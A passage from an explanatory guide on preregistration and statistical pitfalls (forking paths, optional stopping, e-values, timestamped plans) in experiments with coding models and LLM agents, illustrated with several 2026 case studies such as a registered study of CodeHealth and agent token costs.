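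This test needs repeated generations. A non-significant result again does not prove that the effect is constant, so the researcher should also report an upper limit on the variation. If the 40 differences have a variance of 0.29, as expected in the example, the 95% upper limit for the standard deviation of the effect is about 0.49. To learn which tasks the description affects, she can compare kinds of task she chose in advance, such as file handling and sorting. She can also generate fresh programs for the tasks with the largest differences, because luck probably contributed to those differences.

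## What does preregistration prevent in studies of coding models?

Many of the methods above work only if the researcher makes certain choices before she sees the data, such as which metric is primary or how small a difference counts as equivalence. Readers of the paper usually can't tell when she made them. A preregistration is a dated public record of the hypotheses, design and analysis that she files before collecting data. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan.

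### Nine choices make 512 studies

In the example experiment, the researcher could defend either option in every row of this table:

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version available when she began | The update released a month later |
| Temperature | The default | A lower setting, if the model accepts it |
| Wording | "This is a throwaway script" | "I'll delete this after running it once" |
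| Task filter | All 40 tasks | Only tasks the model solves under both conditions |
| Analyser rules | The default set | The default set without style rules |
| Length | Warnings per 100 lines | Warnings per program |
| Failed programs | Include them | Exclude them |
| Judge for readability | A model from one company | A model from another |
| Stopping point | 10 generations | 15 generations |

Two options for each of nine choices make 2⁹ = 512 versions of the study. Three options for each would make 19,683.

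She can search through these versions without meaning to cheat. If the first result disappoints her, she may wonder whether the style rules are adding noise and try the analysis without them, which she probably wouldn't do if the result had pleased her.

Trying alternatives raises the chance of a false positive more when each one requires new programs. Suppose the description has no effect on the programs, and a researcher tries every combination of the two model versions, two temperatures and two wordings. She then has eight separate sets of programs, and the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Changing the analyser rules or the treatment of failed programs only reanalyses the same programs, so the results are correlated and each attempt adds less to that chance, though it still adds some. For example, the original difference of 0.15 warnings had a p-value of 0.034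 when the question was about these 40 tasks and 0.078 when it was about tasks of this kind in general, so a researcher who picks her question after seeing both p-values can report a significant result.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists such choices for behavioural experiments that use AI agents as participants. Some are easy to overlook in coding studies too, such as how often to retry a failed request and how many tokens an agent may use. To show how such choices can affect results, she tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances to the irrelevant number, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1 on her index, where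 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6.

Much of that spread may be real, because models and questions can differ in how much anchoring they produce. Only the outlier rule was purely an analysis choice. The demonstration therefore gives little evidence of how much analysis choices can change the result from a single data set, but it shows that a researcher who reports only three models that agree could make an unstable effect look general.

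### Why cheap reruns make the problem worse

In a study of people, each new attempt means recruiting and paying more participants. At 5 cents per generation, the researcher can generate all 800 programs again for $40. If the description affects no program, 14 reruns cost $560 and give her a better than even chance of at least one significant result. A paper that reports only the significant run will look complete, and anyone who checks its calculations will get the same p-value.

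According to Vaccaro, Horton and colleagues, who use language models as simulated economic agents, draw the opposite conclusion. She quotes them as writing that when an experiment takes a dollar and 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro replies that expense used to limit such searches, and that preregistration now has to limit them instead. She points to literature reviews, which researchers can also redo endlessly at little cost and now routinely register.

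### Adding generations until p falls below 0.05

A researcher can also keep adding data to one experiment until the result is significant. Suppose again that the description has no effect on the programs. She generates one program per task and condition, tests the difference, and stops if p is below 0.05. Otherwise she adds another round of 80 programs and tests all the data again.

| Number of equally spaced looks | Chance of a false positive with p < 0.05 at every look | Threshold at every look that would keep it at 5% |
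|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a study with 100 looks at the data and found false positives in 37.6% of repeats. With no limit on the number of looks, a researcher is certain to reach p < 0.05 eventually.

The simplest remedy is to fix the numbers of tasks and generations in advance and test once. If she wants the option of stopping early, she can plan when to look at the results and use stricter significance thresholds. Patra and Jha give an example with one look halfway, at a threshold of about 0.005, and a final test at about 0.048. For a claim about tasks of this kind, she could look after 20 tasks and again after 40. She would need a difference of about 0.34 warnings per 100 lines to stop at the first look and 0.168 at the end, barely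 more than the 0.167 needed for a single test.

Alpha spending makes this more flexible. The researcher fixes a curve that sets how much of the 5% she may have used by the time each share of the data is in. She can then change the number or timing of the looks, as long as the results don't influence her decision.

Anytime-valid tests let her look as often as she likes. Patra and Jha explain one type, the e-value, as the money held by someone who starts with one unit and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore reject the null hypothesis as soon as the total reaches 20.

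In the example, each round of 80 programs gives an average difference d with a variance of 2.0 / 40 = 0.05. If she bets that the throwaway description adds 0.2 warnings per 100 lines, she multiplies her stake after every round by

**exp(4d − 0.4)**

Each round multiplies the stake by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed difference d is if the true difference is 0.2 than if it is zero. An observed difference of 0.2 multiplies the stake by 1.49, and an observed difference of zero multiplies it by 0.67. Eight rounds in a row with an observed difference of 0.2 would take a starting stake of 1 past 20.

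Being able to check the results after each round reduces power. If the true difference is 0.2, the stake reaches 20 within ten rounds in about 70% of experiments, whereas a one-sided test run once after the tenth round has 88% power. But she can continue after the tenth round without invalidating the test. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, an e-value procedure had a false-positive rate of 2.2%. More rounds can add precision only to a claim about these 40 tasks. To make a claim about tasks of this kind, she would have to add tasks and update the stake after each one.

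She could also stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends this precision-based rule for exploratory and descriptive evaluations. For a metric like warnings per 100 lines, the interval's width hardly depends on the size of the difference, so stopping this way does not favour significant results. The paper also warns that the decision to stop can go wrong if the model changes during the evaluation. In a Bayesian analysis, the posterior distribution is the same whatever the stopping rule, but Patra and Jha note that stopping at a favourable Bayes factor can still produce too many false alarms under some common priors.

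### What to write down

A registration is useful if a stranger could run the study from it and would have nothing left to decide. For the example experiment, it might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The throwaway description changes the average number of warnings on tasks of this kind, in either direction |
| Smallest effect of interest | 0.2 warnings per 100 lines, also used as the equivalence margin |
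| Tasks | The 40 task files, attached |
| Generations | 10 per task and condition, in random order, analysed once |
| Model | Exact identifier, provider, dates of access, temperature, token limit |
| Prompts | Both full texts, and how many others she tried in the pilot |
| Primary metric | Warnings per 100 lines, with the analyser's version and rule file |
| Family of tests | One primary test at 0.05, and Holm's correction for the other 11 metrics |
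| Exclusions | None for failing tests; one retry if no program comes back, then a stated rule for the gap |
| Analysis | A t-test on the 40 task differences, with the code attached |

With 40 tasks, the power to detect the smallest effect of interest is only 65%. The researcher should state this in the registration or add 17 tasks to reach 80%.

Researchers who use Vaccaro's template must also report the history of their pilot, because someone who tried 15 wordings may have kept the one that happened to work. They must give the version and prompt of any model used as a judge, and declare that they have not started collecting data. Their plan may branch if they state the rule for branching in advance. One of Vaccaro's examples is to switch to harder items if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. That rule would have helped İşcan's preregistered study, where one model had too little room to improve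 by the predicted 5 points.

Running the analysis code on simulated data before filing the preregistration is the best check that the plan is complete. For example, the code will stop at an empty program if nobody has decided how to handle one. Simulation can also expose a faulty statistical test. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) simulated his analysis before running the study and found that an ordinary t-test could give false detections in up to 10.6% of repeats when the true effects varied between test scenarios but averaged zero. He then required every result to pass a second test as well, which reduced the rate to 0.6% or less.

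### Proving that the plan came first

Nakayashiki's study is also a good example of how to freeze a plan. He tested whether AI agents that write lessons from their own runs learn the wrong thing from bad luck. The plan, code, prompts and pilot records made up 74 files, and for each one he computed a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character changes. He put the package in the public archive Zenodo and recorded the fingerprint of the full list of hashes in the Bitcoin ledger, where entries are practically impossible to backdate.

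The launch program was set to contact the models only after it had verified all of this. It then ran once and collected about 90,000 answers from 11 models, for a total of $543. Nakayashiki locked and timestamped the results about seven hours after the plan, and ran the registered analysis on them once. The models chose the less reliable of two tools in 11.6% of cases when their memory contained a lesson from a chance failure, compared with 0.4% when it contained an irrelevant note.

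The result for Claude Haiku 5.5 narrowly missed the registered standard for an effect (p = 0.051). One of the model's answers named one tool but gave reasons for choosing the other, and counting it toward the tool its reasons supported would have made the result meet the standard. The preregistered plan required counting the named tool, so Nakayashiki kept the original count and disclosed the mismatch.

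A timestamp proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but someone could have already run the experiment by then. Nakayashiki disclosed five development runs that shaped the design, and readers have to trust that there were no others.

### A registered study of 465 pull requests

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* is a preregistered study of real software. CodeHealth is a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene calculates from faults such as overlong methods and deeply nested conditions. The study tested whether AI agents use more tokens on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, when the surrounding code has a low score. Four review agents and one repair agent processed each of 465 pull requests with each of three models.

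The registration disclosed three pilots. In the first, with 21 pull requests, a better score was correlated with much lower token use (−0.68, p < 0.001), but the pull requests to healthy code were also small. In the second, the correlation disappeared, but 12 of the 13 pull requests to unhealthy code came from a single project. After the second pilot, the team redesigned its sampling to prevent both problems. Without the disclosure, a reader would not know that the main study was the fourth round of data collection.

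The third pilot implied that 465 pull requests were too few for adequate power, because the team needed 711 to 1,516, depending on the model. The study also reports that the minimum detectable effect with 465 was 4.7% to 6.7% fewer tokens per point of CodeHealth. That range is hard to reconcile with the required sample sizes, because it would make 465 just enough to detect the effects that two of the three models had shown in the pilot. By either calculation, a test on any one model could easily have missed a real effect.

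The team therefore registered a rule that the hypothesis would count as supported only if all three models' estimates were negative and at least two of the three 95% intervals excluded zero. If CodeHealth had no effect, about 0.1% of studies would meet this rule with independent estimates, and 2.5% would meet it with identical ones. The rule is strict enough without a correction for three tests.

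The three models reviewed the same pull requests, so the study's roughly 1,400 runs are not independent observations. In pilot data, runs on the same pull request had an intraclass correlation of 0.58, which gives a design effect of 2.16. Pooling all the runs as if they were independent produced a p-value of 0.044. Clustering by pull request raised it to 0.19, and clustering by project raised it to 0.25. The registered plan avoided this error by analysing each model separately, with a random intercept for each project. The team also ran 27 of the pull requests three times each to measure generation noise. Differences between pull requests accounted for about 95% of the variance in a single run for two of the models, but only 70% for Qwen.

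| Model | Pull requests needed, from the pilot | Change in tokens per point of CodeHealth (95% interval) | Change after adjusting for file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,516 | −6.1% (−8.6 to −3.4) | −0.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 861 | −4.8% (−8.1 to −1.4) | −2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 711 | −3.5% (−6.8 to −0.1) | +1.8% |

The result met the registered rule. Registration also made a failed prediction visible. The team had used the third pilot to pick three code smells that it predicted would make repairs more expensive, but only two did. Duplicated code, the one that did not, had ranked second in the pilot with an average correlation of 0.33, but its correlations in the main study were 0.08, 0.01 and −0.03. The correlations for the other two smells also fell, from above 0.3 to between 0.15 and 0.21, as expected when researchers select the strongest of many pilot results.

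Excluding runs that got stuck could have changed the result for one model, Qwen. In 103 pull requests, at least one of Qwen's review agents got stuck and a safeguard stopped it. The team had preregistered that it would keep these runs, because the tokens were a real cost, and report the analysis without them as a check. Leaving them out lowered Qwen's estimate from 4.8% to 2.6%, which was no longer statistically significant. The overall conclusion did not change, but without preregistration the team could have chosen which figure to report for Qwen after seeing both.

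The most serious doubt comes from the analysis in the last column of the table, which the team had not registered. The typical file had 2,146 lines in unhealthy code and 128 in healthy code. After adjustment for file size, the association was not significant for any model. The team argues that large files are part of what makes code unhealthy, so the adjustment removes some of the effect being measured. That is plausible, but the data can't separate the effect of code health from the effect of file size.

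To use a window of computing time, the team started the review agents a day before filing the registration. By the time it filed, DeepSeek had finished reviewing 241 pull requests and Qwen 84, and reviews account for about 85% of the tokens in a typical run. The registration wrongly stated that the agents had not yet run. The team corrected this a month later and says that nobody had read the stored results before filing, but readers cannot verify that.

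During data collection, the team found a fault that could send an agent millions of characters from a single file. It stopped the study, filed an amendment two days after the original registration, and collected the data again for all 67 affected pull requests. Deleting the most expensive runs without reporting it would have been easier, but readers could not have judged whether the deletion was justified.

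### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

The late filing points to a general weakness in preregistration, because a researcher can run the whole experiment on a public model, see the result, and then register it. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop their prompts and analysis on current models, register them with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. This prevents researchers from searching for a favourable prompt on that model before they register.

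Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models labelled peer reviews as written by a person or by AI, although all the reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The researchers tried 11 set-ups on each of 20 models. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In their own registered test, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared.

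For the diary result, a set-up counted as producing a false effect if it chose the second day for at least 53 of 100 diaries, which coin flips would do 31% of the time. The 27% of false effects that carried over is about what chance would produce, which supports the claim that a favourable prompt for one model rarely works on the next. But a significance test would have required 59%, and only two results in the table reached that, so most of these false effects would not have misled a reader who asked for a p-value.

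The wait for a new model is short for a prompt experiment on code, with a median of about ten days when models from four companies were eligible. The main drawback is that a researcher who wants to know how one particular model responds to the word "throwaway" can't learn that from its successor. She can only test whether the effect is general enough to appear there too.

### Exploration, withdrawn models and selective records

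Some researchers object that registration discourages exploration, and that many of the most interesting behaviours of language models came as surprises. Vaccaro answers that a registered study may still explore, as long as the paper labels the unplanned findings. Researchers can also use separate tasks for exploration and confirmation. Lin recommends a similar split for prompts that classify text, with refinement on a development set and confirmation on held-out data.

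If a researcher sets aside 20 of her 60 tasks for exploration, her power to detect a difference of 0.2 in the main test falls from 82% to 65%. But she can try any number of wordings, metrics and analysers on those 20 without affecting the false-positive rate on the other 40. This split is the best arrangement when tasks are easy to write.

A company may also withdraw or change a model during a study. Thomas and colleagues' template includes a rule for withdrawn models, so that the choice of replacement does not depend on the results so far. For the example experiment, a simple rule would be to start again with a named substitute if fewer than half of the programs have been generated, and otherwise to analyse only the complete tasks. Generating the programs in random order protects against unannounced changes, because an update will then affect both conditions about equally. Using a downloaded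 model avoids the problem. The CodeHealth team ran a fixed version of Qwen on its own machines, but could not verify that the two hosted models stayed the same.

Publishing code with its commit history, the record of every saved change, does not make preregistration unnecessary, although software researchers sometimes think it does. The history can be selective because the researcher chooses what to save and can rewrite it before publication, and the dates come from her own computer. Vaccaro adds that open code lets others repeat the final experiment but does not reveal the prompts and models that the researcher abandoned. Repeating the experiment with newly generated code would expose a lucky run, but not a wording that she picked from 15 because it had the largest effect, since that wording would probably work again.

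A researcher could also use registrations selectively, by filing ten and citing only the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues point out that the registry AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, and that the Open Science Framework makes every registration public after a set period. These measures make selection easier to discover, provided someone checks.

Preregistration also doesn't fix a bad metric, such as an analyser score that mostly measures file length. In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan before the study begins and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. This early review can help, because a reviewer who knows the field could object to the metric while there is still time to change it.

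### Whether registration changes results

The clearest difference comes from psychology, where a 2021 comparison by Scheel and colleagues, cited by Patra and Jha, found support for the first hypothesis in 96% of standard articles but only 44% of registered reports. Some of this 52-point gap probably reflects the kind of study that people submit as a registered report, such as a test of a doubtful earlier finding, but the whole gap is hard to explain by choice of topic alone. It also combines two effects, since registered reports limit flexible analysis and stop journals from rejecting negative results.

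*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) ran a more controlled test, with language models as the analysts. Each of 11 models analysed 240 experiments from which the researchers had removed any effect, and could revise its method for adjusting the data over ten rounds. When the models worked on the complete data and received the p-value of every attempt, they reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments. When they had to commit to each method before receiving the next batch of data, the range was 5.4% to 7.9%, closer to the intended 5%.

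The researchers then took all the methods the models had proposed under the stricter rule, applied them to the complete data, and reported the most significant result. The false-positive rate rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1%. Since the methods were the same, the stricter rule's protection had come from the order of the steps.
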